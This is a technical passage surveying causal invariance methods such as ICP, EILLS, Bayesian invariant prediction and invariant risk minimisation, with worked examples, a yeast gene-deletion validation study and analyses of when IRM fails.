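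A later method, FAIR (focused adversarial invariant regularisation), extends EILLS to nonlinear rules such as neural networks. A rule f gives the correct average of Y given the features in S if and only if its residual Y − f is uncorrelated with *every* function of those features. EILLS checks only the features themselves, whereas FAIR trains a second model, the adversary, to find functions that are correlated with the residual, and trains f to leave none. According to Gu and colleagues, gradient descent works well for this in practice, but there is no proof that it finds the best solution. Fu and Jiang adapt EILLS by replacing the average of Y with a chosen quantile. This can reveal causes that affect only the tails of Y's distribution, such as a pollutant that harms only the most severely affected patients.

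NegDRO, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for a rule with the same error in every environment. It minimises the largest weighted sum of the errors, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. If two environments have errors R1 > R2 and no weight may be below −γ, the largest sum is R1 + γ(R1 − R2), so the method penalises a difference between the errors. Unlike EILLS, NegDRO can allow for hidden confounders, but it assumes that the whole system is linear and that the environments only add disturbances to the features.

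### Probabilities for sets

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, calculate a probability for each set instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their method, Bayesian invariant prediction (BIP), starts with a prior probability p(S) that S is the set of invariant features. The probability after seeing the data is proportional to

p(S) × Π g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S)

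where the product runs over all the observations. The denominator is the density of the observed y given the features in S in its own environment, and the numerator is the corresponding density in the pooled data. If S is invariant, the two are equal and every factor is 1. Otherwise the product tends to shrink towards zero as the data accumulate.

With Gaussian densities and 100 patients from each hospital, the product for the empty set in environments A and B is typically about 1/25,000. With ten patients from each, it is about 1/3. ICP would usually accept the empty set on the smaller sample and report nothing, but BIP still counts that sample as weak evidence against the empty set.

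Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior probability concentrates on the correct set as the data grow, if only one set is invariant. That is a strong assumption, because adding an irrelevant feature to the parents normally gives another invariant set. If several sets are invariant, the data can't be used to distinguish them, and their probabilities still depend on the prior. The table compares the methods for the lung example with unlimited data, a large γ for EILLS and equal prior probabilities for BIP.

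| Environments | Invariant sets | ICP | EILLS | BIP: probability of X1 | BIP: probability of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} | {X1, X2} | 1 | 1/2 |
| A and C | ∅, {X1} | ∅ | {X1} | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | {X1} | {X1} | {X1} | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities from BIP preserve information that ICP discards, such as that A and C rule out the test reading as a cause. However, a researcher who reports only the most probable set loses this information and may include an effect of Y.

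Exact calculation again requires evaluating all 2^p sets. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues use an approximation, BIP-VI, which estimates one inclusion probability per feature.

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) also models the unstable features. In its model, each feature either has a single coefficient in the equation for Y or depends on Y, with a coefficient that may differ between environments. The method uses the data to judge which description fits each feature better. A second step removes features that don't help to predict Y.

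### Integer programming

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* gives a faster way to search the sets. It defines a score for how far a set is from having the same coefficients and error variance in every environment. Each feature has a variable that is 1 if the feature is in the set and 0 if not. The algorithm first allows fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the score for a whole family of sets. If that bound is higher than the best score found so far, the algorithm can discard the family without examining its members. If the algorithm stops early, the bounds still show how far its answer may be from the best one. In the worst case the number of families still grows exponentially, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness result.

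The paper uses the score in two ways. The first, similar to EILLS, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for instability. The second is closer to ICP and, for each feature, finds the most stable set that excludes it. If even that set is clearly unstable, every invariant set must contain the feature, so the feature is a direct cause. In environments A and B, the sets without exposure are ∅ and {X2}. Both are unstable, so the procedure reports exposure as a direct cause. It doesn't report the test reading, because {X1} leaves it out and is stable.

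The second procedure found more causes than ICP in simulations and in data from a controlled physical system, while keeping false claims at the intended rate. Its guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the samples become large, whereas the Chow test is valid in samples of any size if the noise is Gaussian.

The paper's warning about the Causal Dantzig also applies to EILLS, NegDRO and BIP. When the environments vary too little, these methods may select variables that are not causes and miss some true parents, whereas ICP and the second integer-programming procedure would report fewer causes or none. For someone planning an expensive experiment or a medical treatment, a false claim may well be worse than no claim. The methods that choose one set are more attractive when there is good reason to think the environments disturb all the effects of Y.

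### Checking predictions against gene deletions

The yeast data mentioned earlier can be used to test whether these methods find real causes. Peters and colleagues treated the 160 undisturbed samples as one environment and the 1,479 strains with a deleted gene as the other.

To predict the effect of deleting a gene without using data from that deletion, they divided the deleted genes into three groups and, for each gene, analysed only the strains from the other two groups. For each target, a regression method called boosting first selected ten candidate causes. ICP then tested sets of up to three of these, which reduced the number of sets per analysis from about 39 billion to 176.

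Peters and colleagues set the level for each target at 0.01/1,479, so that the probability of any false claim in the whole study would be at most 1% if all the assumptions held. They then checked each claim against the held-back deletion, using the extreme 1% tails as the criterion. They also required the deleted gene's own measured activity to be that extreme, and 38 of the deletions did not meet this requirement.

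To put ICP's six correct claims out of eight in context, the researchers took the eight strongest predictions of each of the other methods:

| Method | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| ICP with the residual test | 6 |
| ICP with the Chow test | 6 |
| GIES, which searches for a causal graph using the deletions | 2 |
| IDA, which estimates effects from undisturbed samples only | 2 |
| Correlation in the pooled data | 2 |
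| Correlation in the undisturbed samples | 1 |

About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet the criterion, so eight independent random guesses would include six or more correct ones only about once in 70,000 attempts. The result depended somewhat on the method. Selecting the candidates with the lasso instead of boosting gave five correct claims out of eight. When the researchers did not require eight claims, the Chow test produced only four, three of which were correct.

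Two errors in eight claims are many more than the 1% level should allow. Peters and colleagues mention nonlinear effects, hidden variables and unintended side effects of a deletion as possible reasons. One of the "errors" may also be a real effect, since they had no repeated measurements to check it. The criterion can also count a false claim as correct, because a deletion with no effect would still meet it about 2% of the time.

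The study also shows how little ICP may find. About nine million pairs of genes could be checked using the deletions, and more than 800,000 met the criterion, including indirect effects, but ICP identified only eight pairs. This is partly because the level was strict and only results with a single cause were kept. Wu and colleagues later applied BIP-VI to the same experiments using all the genes, without first selecting candidates. It was the most accurate of the methods they compared. The others needed a preliminary selection and usually made very few predictions or inaccurate ones.

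## How does invariant risk minimisation extend the argument to learned features?

ICP misses a cause such as exposure if the researcher records only the sum and difference of exposure and the test reading. Photographs present the same problem on a larger scale. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation takes place between the real things in front of the camera, not between the hundreds of thousands of pixels. A cow that stands slightly further to the left is still a cow, but its shape falls on different pixels.

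*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) explains that earlier methods mainly used independence tests to choose subsets of the recorded features, whereas IRM constructs new features by searching a continuous space of transformations. IRM can therefore use the same gradient-based training as ordinary neural networks.

### One rule for all environments

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. The representation Φ turns the input X into features Φ(X), and the rule w turns those features into a prediction. In a neural network, w is usually the last layer and Φ is everything before it. Write R_e(w∘Φ) for the average error of the combined predictor in environment e. Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* if there is a single rule w that is optimal in every environment, so that no other rule based on the same features has a smaller error in any of them. IRM looks for the most accurate predictor of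 this kind:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w
subject to: for every training environment e, w minimises R_e(w′∘Φ) over all rules w′

The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for a single Φ already requires a separate minimisation in each environment.

For the two most common measures of error, the constraint has a simple meaning. Suppose the features take the value h, and let m be the average of Y given h in environment e. With squared error, the expected cost of predicting c is the variance of Y given h plus (m − c)², which is smallest at c = m. With cross-entropy and a label that is 0 or 1, the expected cost of predicting the probability p is

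−m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = m. In both cases the best prediction is the average of Y given the features, so a single rule can be optimal everywhere only if

E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for all pairs of environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both.

A representation that gives every input the same value satisfies this condition whenever the average of Y is the same in all environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that this empty representation therefore elicits an invariant predictor. When the empty set is invariant, ICP selects no variables. IRM, like EILLS, instead chooses the invariant predictor with the smallest error, so both would use the test reading in environments A and B of the lung example.

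### Averages instead of whole distributions

ICP requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to be the same in every environment, while IRM requires only the average of Y given the features to be the same. These requirements are equivalent for a yes-or-no label, because the average determines the distribution. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, notes that with cross-entropy loss and no restriction on w, IRM's constraint becomes Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), which is ICP's condition applied to learned features.

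In regression, however, the difference can be decisive. Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues resembles the lung example, but the noise of Y changes too:

X1 ~ N(0, σ²)
Y = X1 + N(0, σ²)
X2 = Y + N(0, 1)

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table shows the regression coefficients and the remaining variance of Y.

| Features | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 | ICP's condition | IRM's condition |
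|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | variance 20 | variance 40 | Fails | Holds |
| X1 | coefficient 1, variance 10 | coefficient 1, variance 20 | Fails | Holds |
| X2 | coefficient 20/21, variance 20/21 | coefficient 40/41, variance 40/41 | Fails | Fails |
| X1 and X2 | coefficients 1/11 and 10/11, variance 10/11 | coefficients 1/21 and 20/21, variance 20/21 | Fails | Fails |

ICP rejects every set, including the true cause, and reports nothing. IRM accepts X1 and chooses it over the empty representation because X1 has half the error. Ordinary regression on the pooled data would give X1 a coefficient of 1/16 and X2 a coefficient of 15/16, with an average squared training error of 15/16, compared with 15 for the causal rule. But if a new environment fixed X2 at one million, the pooled rule's predictions would be wrong by more than 900,000.

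Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise of Y to change because noise levels vary in real problems without affecting the best prediction. They require only that the average of Y given its parents stays the same and that the variance stays within a finite range.

But a weaker condition also accepts more wrong answers. In the earlier example where EILLS went wrong because it compared only coefficients, IRM would also select the test reading over exposure. Rosenfeld and colleagues list several later objectives that return to the stronger requirement.

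### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Solving the inner minimisations exactly for every candidate Φ is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive an approximation, IRMv1.

They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty. The new objective is

Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)]

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ controls the weight of the penalty. With a finite λ, exact invariance is no longer guaranteed, because training may accept some instability in exchange for a smaller error.

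To choose D, they consider squared error and restrict w to linear rules. The best linear rule in environment e then solves the normal equations

E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w = E_e[Φ(X)Y]

The squared distance between w and this solution doesn't work as D, although it is an obvious choice. In Example 1, let Φ(X) = (X1, cX2) and w = (1, 0), so that c = 0 is the right answer. For σ² = 10, the squared distance is 0 at c = 0, but about 1.7 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1. As c shrinks towards zero, the optimal coefficient of cX2 grows and the distance grows with it, so gradient descent would push c away from zero.

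Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how badly w violates the normal equations:

D = ‖E_e[Φ(X)(wᵀΦ(X) − Y)]‖²

This penalty is zero when the prediction error is uncorrelated with every feature in Φ(X), as in EILLS. In the example it equals 100c², which falls smoothly to zero at c = 0. However, the penalty only requires w to be the best *linear* rule. For example, the representation Φ(X) = 0 has no penalty even if the average of Y differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues expect the error term to exclude this case, but leave open whether it excludes every predictor that isn't truly invariant.

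The penalty can also be avoided by rescaling. Dividing Φ by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the penalty a million times smaller. Fixing w prevents this, and Φ can adjust to give the same predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues set w to 1, so Φ(X) is a single number, the prediction itself.

For linear predictors vᵀX and squared error, they prove that this loses no invariant predictors. Some representation elicits v as an invariant predictor if and only if, in every environment,

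E_e[vᵀX(vᵀX − Y)] = 0

In Example 1, the only solutions are v = (1, 0), the causal rule, and v = (0, 0), which is always a solution. Environments A and B of the lung example have two more, (1/2, 1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2). Since the solutions can be isolated points, the result may depend on where training starts. The single number also no longer shows how many separate features the prediction uses, which matters for the theorem below.

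The last step extends the penalty to other measures of error. For squared error, the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, taken at w = 1, is 2E_e[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)], which is twice the violation of the normal equation. The same derivative can be computed for cross-entropy, so IRMv1 minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The IRMv1 penalty is positive if scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the error in some environment. This is easy to compute, but it is a much weaker check than the original constraint. The penalty is zero when no rescaling helps, even if some other rule based on the same output would do better in one environment.

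### How many environments are enough?

Even the original constraint covers only the training environments. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives conditions under which a predictor that is invariant in training is also invariant elsewhere. It assumes that unobserved variables Z1 and Z2 generate the data:

Y = γᵀZ1 + ε
X = S(Z1, Z2)

The stable variables Z1 have the same linear relation to Y in every environment, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The unstable variables Z2 may be correlated with Z1 and ε in any way. The matrix S mixes Z1 and Z2 into d recorded features X, but some linear function of X must recover Z1. The sum and difference of exposure and the test reading are an example with d = 2.

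Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, which means that it keeps r independent combinations of the recorded features. Suppose that a rule w satisfies the normal equations on Φ in every training environment. The theorem says that the predictor is then invariant in all environments if the training environments lie in *linear general position of degree r*, which requires that

- there are more than d − r + d/r training environments (the theorem itself says "at least"), and
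- for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

To prove this, let x be the difference between the predictor's coefficients and the correct ones, which recover γᵀZ1. The normal equations imply that Φ maps each vector in the second condition to zero. A matrix of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, but these vectors would span more than d − r dimensions if x were nonzero. So x must be zero, and the predictor is correct.

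With ten recorded features, the theorem requires more than 19 environments for a representation of rank 1 but only more than 7 for one of rank 5, so a representation that discards less is easier to verify. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In Example 1, which has two features and a representation of rank 1, the theorem requires more than three environments, although two are enough. Their simulations used only three environments with 20 features, ten of them causes. IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight set-ups, including those that mixed the causes and effects.

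The second condition is harder to judge. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it holds with probability one if the covariance matrices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, but real environments may differ in much more limited ways. Even a hundred hospitals would not meet the condition if they differed only in how much exposure varies, as A and B do.

The theorem applies to a representation of a given rank that already satisfies the normal equations. It doesn't guarantee that minimising IRM's objective will find one. The objective doesn't favour a high rank, and IRMv1 produces only a single number. Arjovsky and colleagues also couldn't prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, which are needed for photographs.

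### Coloured digits

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST from the MNIST digits, using the same probabilities as the earlier coloured-digit example in which shape is the cause. They first gave each picture a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They coloured the picture red or green according to the final label, but switched the colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

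To see how the penalty works, we can compare a rule that uses only colour with one that uses only shape. The best colour rule for the pooled data predicts the label with 85% confidence. Its average cross-entropy is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the shape rule, so ordinary training selects colour. But 85% is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the derivative in the penalty is about 0.087 in one and −0.087 in the other. For the shape rule, the derivative is zero in both. The shape rule therefore has the lower penalised loss once λ is greater than about 19.

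In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues reported the following accuracies, averaged over ten runs. The rows for random guessing and the best invariant rule contain theoretical values.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Best invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

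ERM relies mainly on colour and does far worse than guessing in the test. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% accuracy on new pictures from the training environments, so ERM probably also memorised some of the training pictures. IRM's test accuracy is within about six points of that of the model trained without colour. IRM is not perfectly invariant, though, particularly for its most extreme outputs, where there were few examples to compare.

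This was close to an ideal case for IRM, because the training environments differed only in how reliably colour predicted the label. Lopez-Paz, who helped to develop IRM, conceded in 2026 that there had been limited evidence that it outperformed ERM.

### Are the learned features causes?

In Coloured MNIST, IRM would learn to use the digit's shape whether shape was a cause or an effect of the label, because the data would be the same either way. In the original version, the label depends on the shape. One could instead toss a coin to choose the label, pick a digit whose shape agrees with it 75% of the time, and then colour the picture as before. This would produce exactly the same combinations of shape, colour and label, but changing the digit would no longer change the label.

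The model that Rosenfeld and colleagues use to analyse IRM has the same ambiguity. The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, and it causes a stable feature z, which is normal with mean yμ and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that y is 1 given z are

2μz/σ² + log(η/(1 − η))

This is an ordinary logistic regression of y on z, with the same coefficients in every environment, so one could also draw z first and then choose y with these odds. For this reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the two causal directions as "a priori indistinguishable". If the label causes all the features, none of them is a direct cause of the label, and a predictor limited to direct causes has no features to use. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls such a predictor vacuous. IRM can still find a useful stable feature in this case, but that feature isn't a cause of the label.

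Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, where they trained classifiers to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They treat the genre as a cause of the description, since it influences what the writer says. They inserted the word "pine" or "ash" throughout each text. The inserted word matched the genre in 70% of the texts in one training environment, 90% in the other, and none of the test texts. ERM's test accuracy was 14.7% and IRM's was 72.8%. IRM also did better than ERM in the other eight experiments. In most of those, the researchers regard the text as the cause of the label.

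However, Grunenwald and colleagues kept the class proportions the same in all environments, and explain that effects of the label are generally stable predictors only under this condition. In the reversed version of Coloured MNIST, the label is 1 with probability 75% for digits 5 to 9 and 25% for digits 0 to 4. If 90% of the labels were 1 instead of half of them, these probabilities would rise to 96% and 75%. If shape causes the label, having more high digits produces more labels of 1, but the two probabilities stay at 75% and 25%. Environments with different class proportions can therefore provide evidence about the causal direction, but only if the researcher can assume that the mechanism linking shape and label is the same in all of them.

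Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give a more general classification. They consider environments that share a causal structure but differ in how Y is associated with nuisance factors, such as the lighting of a photograph. The stable part of the input is the part that these factors do not affect. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit this description. In each family, something different stays the same across environments:

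| Family | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | An eye disease damages blood vessels that are visible in a photograph | The stable part given Y |
| Confounded outcome | The quality of a review affects whether readers find it helpful, but so does how upbeat they are | The stable part on its own |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests measure both causes and effects of a disease | Y given the stable part |

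The third family is the only one in which the stable part consists of the parents of Y and the only one in which IRM's condition holds without further assumptions. A researcher needs to know how the data arose to tell which family applies.

Even for a familiar task, it can be hard to decide whether an image causes its label or the label causes the image. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which two students disagree about this. One recalls the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf's view that the digit a writer has in mind causes the pixels of the handwritten digit. The other replies that most labels come from people who looked at the picture, so the pixels cause the label. They agree that an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result is different, because nobody derived the label from the picture.

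Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove that invariance alone cannot identify unobserved causal variables. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless states as a proposition that any solution to IRM's objective captures the causal features, provided the environments are diverse enough. For the proof, Fokoué cites Arjovsky and colleagues and equates invariant relations with causal mechanisms. But Theorem 9 doesn't require Z1 to cause Y. If Y and one of its effects have the same joint Gaussian distribution in every environment, that effect can serve as Z1. Another proof in Fokoué's paper assumes that a feature with an unchanging relation to Y is "invariant and hence causal", but the reversed digits are a counterexample.

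The proposition is more plausible if "diverse enough" means that the environments disturb every effect of Y. The shape of the reversed digits would then be unstable, and the IRM objective would favour discarding it. But this is a strong assumption about causes and effects, much like Patel's descendant activation, and it seems hard to check for photographs, where the effects of Y are not among the recorded variables.

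## When does invariant risk minimisation recover the stable features, and when does it fail?

IRM selects the most accurate predictor that is optimal in every training environment. Even with unlimited data, that predictor may rely on unstable features if there are too few environments, or if the representation is flexible enough to behave differently where there are no training data. The gradient penalty in IRMv1 also allows some predictors that violate the original constraint. If the stable features completely determine the label, the constraint excludes very little.

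### Too few environments

Besides the label y (1 or −1) and the stable features, here written z_c, the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues use to analyse IRM has d_e unstable features,

z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I)

The mean μ_e and the variance σ_e² depend on the environment, and all the features are independent given the label. The recorded data are a function of z_c and z_e that loses no information.

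Their Theorem 5.1 covers the case where this function and the representation Φ are both linear. With E training environments:

- If E > d_e, every predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores z_e, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor that uses z_e satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the best stable predictor. IRM therefore prefers it.

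For example, let there be two unstable features z1 and z2 with variance 1, and let their mean be (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second. In this model the best weights for predicting the log-odds of the label are 2μ_e/σ_e², which gives (2, 0) and (0, 4). Both features look clearly unstable. But consider the combination

p = (2z1 + z2)/√5

When y = 1, p has mean 2/√5 (about 0.894) and variance 1 in both environments. Its best weight is also about 1.79 in both, so no amount of data from these environments could show that p is unstable.

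Suppose there is also one stable feature with mean 0.5y and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The table gives the accuracy of the best rule from the training environments, both in those environments and in a new one where the unstable features have mean (−1, −2).

| Features used | Training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| p | 81.4% | 3.7% |
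| Both | 84.7% | 9.4% |

The second row illustrates Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues, under which a predictor that uses *only* unstable features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best stable predictor when E ≤ d_e. The main condition is that the combined unstable feature must separate the two labels better than the stable features do (here 0.894 against 0.5). In their numerical examples, this condition held until the number of environments was roughly the number of unstable features minus the number of stable ones.

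A third training environment with mean (1, 1) would show that p is not invariant, since its best weight there is 2.68. It would also rule out every other combination of z1 and z2. When all the variances are 1, a linear representation of the unstable features can pass only if it maps the three means to the same point. The differences between the means include (1, −2) and (0, 1), which are linearly independent, so the representation would have to give both features zero weight.

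Some third environments would not help. The mean (1/2, 1) lies on the line between the first two, and p has a mean of 0.894 there too. A mean of (1, 1) would also fail to expose p if the variance were 1.5, because the best weight would again be 1.79. The theorem excludes these degenerate cases. They have probability zero if the means and variances are random, but real environments could easily come close to them.

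### How different the environments are

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a similar model with a numerical target and measure how thoroughly the environments disturb the unstable features. For each pair of environments, they multiply the difference between the two vectors μ_e by its own transpose, then sum the resulting matrices. The smallest eigenvalue of the sum measures how much the environments disturb the least disturbed combination of features. In the example, it is 0 for the first two environments and about 0.39 after adding an environment with mean (1, 1). Checking one feature at a time would miss the problem, because the mean of z2 already differs by 2 between the first two environments.

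For the smallest eigenvalue to be positive, there must be at least d_e + 1 environments, in line with Theorem 5.1. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the environments disturb every combination of unstable features to a comparable degree γ, the number of samples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(|E|γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k the number of stable ones and |E| the number of environments. Halving the differences between environments therefore quadruples the data required. In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. Ten times as much data increased it from 70% to 100%.

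These simulations used 20 features, four of them stable, and by default only four environments, whereas the eigenvalue condition would require 17. Four can be enough because the methods selected individual features instead of constructing new combinations. In the example above, two environments are enough to show that z1, z2 and the pair {z1, z2} are all unstable. The combination p misleads only methods that can combine features, as IRM was designed to do.

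Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove a related result for inputs and labels that can take only finitely many values. They assume that the probabilities of these values are analytic functions of parameters that vary between environments. (Analytic functions are so smooth that their behaviour in a small region determines them everywhere.) Almost any two environments are then enough to find the exact invariant predictors for the whole family of environments, because a representation can group the input values in only finitely many ways, and two randomly chosen environments will rule out every unstable grouping. With continuous data there are infinitely many possibilities to rule out, and the proof no longer works for a finite number of environments.

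The number of environments IRM needs depends on how many ways the unstable features can vary. In Coloured MNIST, colour is the only unstable feature, so two environments can be enough. Nobody knows how many unstable dimensions photographs have, but the number is unlikely to be small.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three stable and six unstable features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy from the stable features, and nearly 100% from the unstable ones as long as their relation to the label did not change. With up to six environments, IRM usually behaved like ERM and failed badly when the researchers reversed the unstable correlations. With more than six, it came close to the best stable predictor. Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues would have required more than nine. Training was unstable, however, and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers tuned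 the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

IRM also returns a single predictor, with no sign that others satisfied the constraint, whereas BIP divides the probability among all the invariant sets.

### Flexible representations

Neural networks use nonlinear representations, and for these Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but isn't. Their Theorem 6.1 describes it as follows, with the variance of the unstable features set to 1 for simplicity:

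1. Draw a ball around the mean of the unstable features for each training environment and label, large enough to contain almost all the examples.
2. Inside the balls, let Φ output only the stable features.
3. Outside the balls, let Φ output all the features.
4. Apply the ERM rule for all the features to this output.

The predictor is identical to the best stable predictor inside the balls and to ERM outside them. The share of training examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features. With 100 such features and balls of radius √200, it is at most about four in a million. IRMv1's penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so it barely penalises the predictor for matching ERM outside the balls.

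If a new environment is far enough from all the training environments, almost all its examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable correlations are also strongly reversed there, the theorem gives an error rate close to or above 97.5%.

This proves that such a predictor exists but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect IRM to select it in many cases, because ERM is more accurate than the stable predictor on the few training examples outside the balls. They extend the result to several alternatives to IRM. It is hard to see how any training objective could avoid the problem without further assumptions, since the training data barely constrain a flexible function in regions where they contain almost no examples.

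Kamath and colleagues reply that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise the training environments. The training environments may overlap with one another, but the new environment must barely overlap with them. In Coloured MNIST, every combination of shape and colour occurs in every environment, so the environments overlap completely. ERM still relies on the colour there, so IRM can still be useful. But if a classifier is trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts, with no images of beaches, the invariance of its predictions in training gives little reason to trust it on a beach.

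### What the gradient penalty lets through

IRMv1 can also fail with unlimited data from any number of fully overlapping environments. Kamath and colleagues show this by reducing Coloured MNIST to two features, the shape X1 and the colour X2. Each feature, like the label Y, is either 1 or −1. The shape differs from the label with probability α in every environment, while the colour differs from it with probability β_e, which varies between environments.

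They compare exact IRM with its linear relaxation, which requires the derivative in IRMv1's penalty to be zero. IRMv1 approaches this relaxation as the penalty weight λ grows. The table shows the losses (half the average squared error) for α = 0.1 when the training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25.

| Predictor | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
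| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The relaxation does worse than ERM in the test environment. Léon Bottou, who helped to develop IRM, supplied a short calculation that explains why. Let the prediction be f = w1X1 + w2X2, and write a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e for the correlations of the shape and the colour with the label. The derivative is zero if E_e[f(f − Y)] = 0, or

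w1² + w2² + 2w1w2ab_e = w1a + w2b_e

For this to hold at two different values of b_e, the terms that contain b_e must be equal and so must the others:

2w1w2a = w2 and w1² + w2² = w1a

If w2 = 0, then w1 is either 0 or a, and w1 = a is the exact IRM predictor. But if w2 is not zero, there are two more solutions, with

w1 = 1/(2a) and w2 = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

For α = 0.1, these are w1 = 0.625 and w2 = ±0.331. They satisfy the condition for every value of b_e, so adding environments does not remove them.

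The solution with positive w2 has a loss of about 0.25 − 0.165b_e, compared with 0.18 for exact IRM. IRMv1 therefore returns this solution whenever β_e averages less than about 0.29 over the training environments. Increasing λ hurts in this example because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM solution towards one that relies more on colour.

The penalty accepts this solution because rescaling its outputs would not reduce the error in any environment. When the shape and colour both indicate label 1, the solution predicts 0.96, while the true averages of Y are 0.95 and 0.93 in the two training environments. When the shape indicates 1 and the colour −1, it predicts 0.29, while the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The prediction is too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. The original constraint would reject the solution because the true averages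 differ between the environments.

The extra solutions exist only if a² > 1/2, which means α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. For the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure when α is below 0.077. The original Coloured MNIST has α = 0.25, so experiments on it could not have revealed this problem.

All the predictors in the table except the last choose the class that the shape indicates, so they are 90% accurate in every environment. The failure affects only their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with α = 0.1, IRMv1 lost its usual advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss. The calculation predicts that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM if the model were perfectly trained.

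### Choosing among invariant predictors

Even the exact version of IRM can select a poor predictor when several predictors are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features X1 and X2 take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average of Y is 0.3X1 given X1 alone and 0.3X2 given X2 alone, so both are invariant predictors. No invariant predictor uses both features, because their joint relation to Y changes across environments.

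X1 is 0 with probability 1/3 in every environment, and X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ_e, where θ_e lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The predictor based on X1 has a loss of 0.47, and the one based on X2 has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ_e. If θ_e is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the X2 predictor because its loss is lower. As θ_e approaches 1/3 in new environments, the relation between X2 and Y stays the same, but X2 becomes uninformative because it is almost always 0, and the predictor's loss approaches 0.5, the same as for always predicting 0.

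Requiring the joint distribution of the features and the label to be the same in every environment would exclude X2. Kamath and colleagues consider this requirement too strict in general, because no predictor can meet it if the label's distribution differs between environments.

### Labels without noise

A predictor that is always right in training is optimal in every training environment, even if it relies on unstable features. So if the stable features completely determine the label, every predictor that is perfect in training satisfies IRM's constraint.

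Suppose that X1 = Y in every environment, while X2 = Y/2 in one training environment and X2 = Y in the other. The signs of X1, X2 and X1 + X2 all give the correct label in both training environments, and nothing in IRM's objective favours X1. In a new environment where X2 = −2Y, the sign of X1 is still always correct, but the signs of X2 and X1 + X2 are always wrong.

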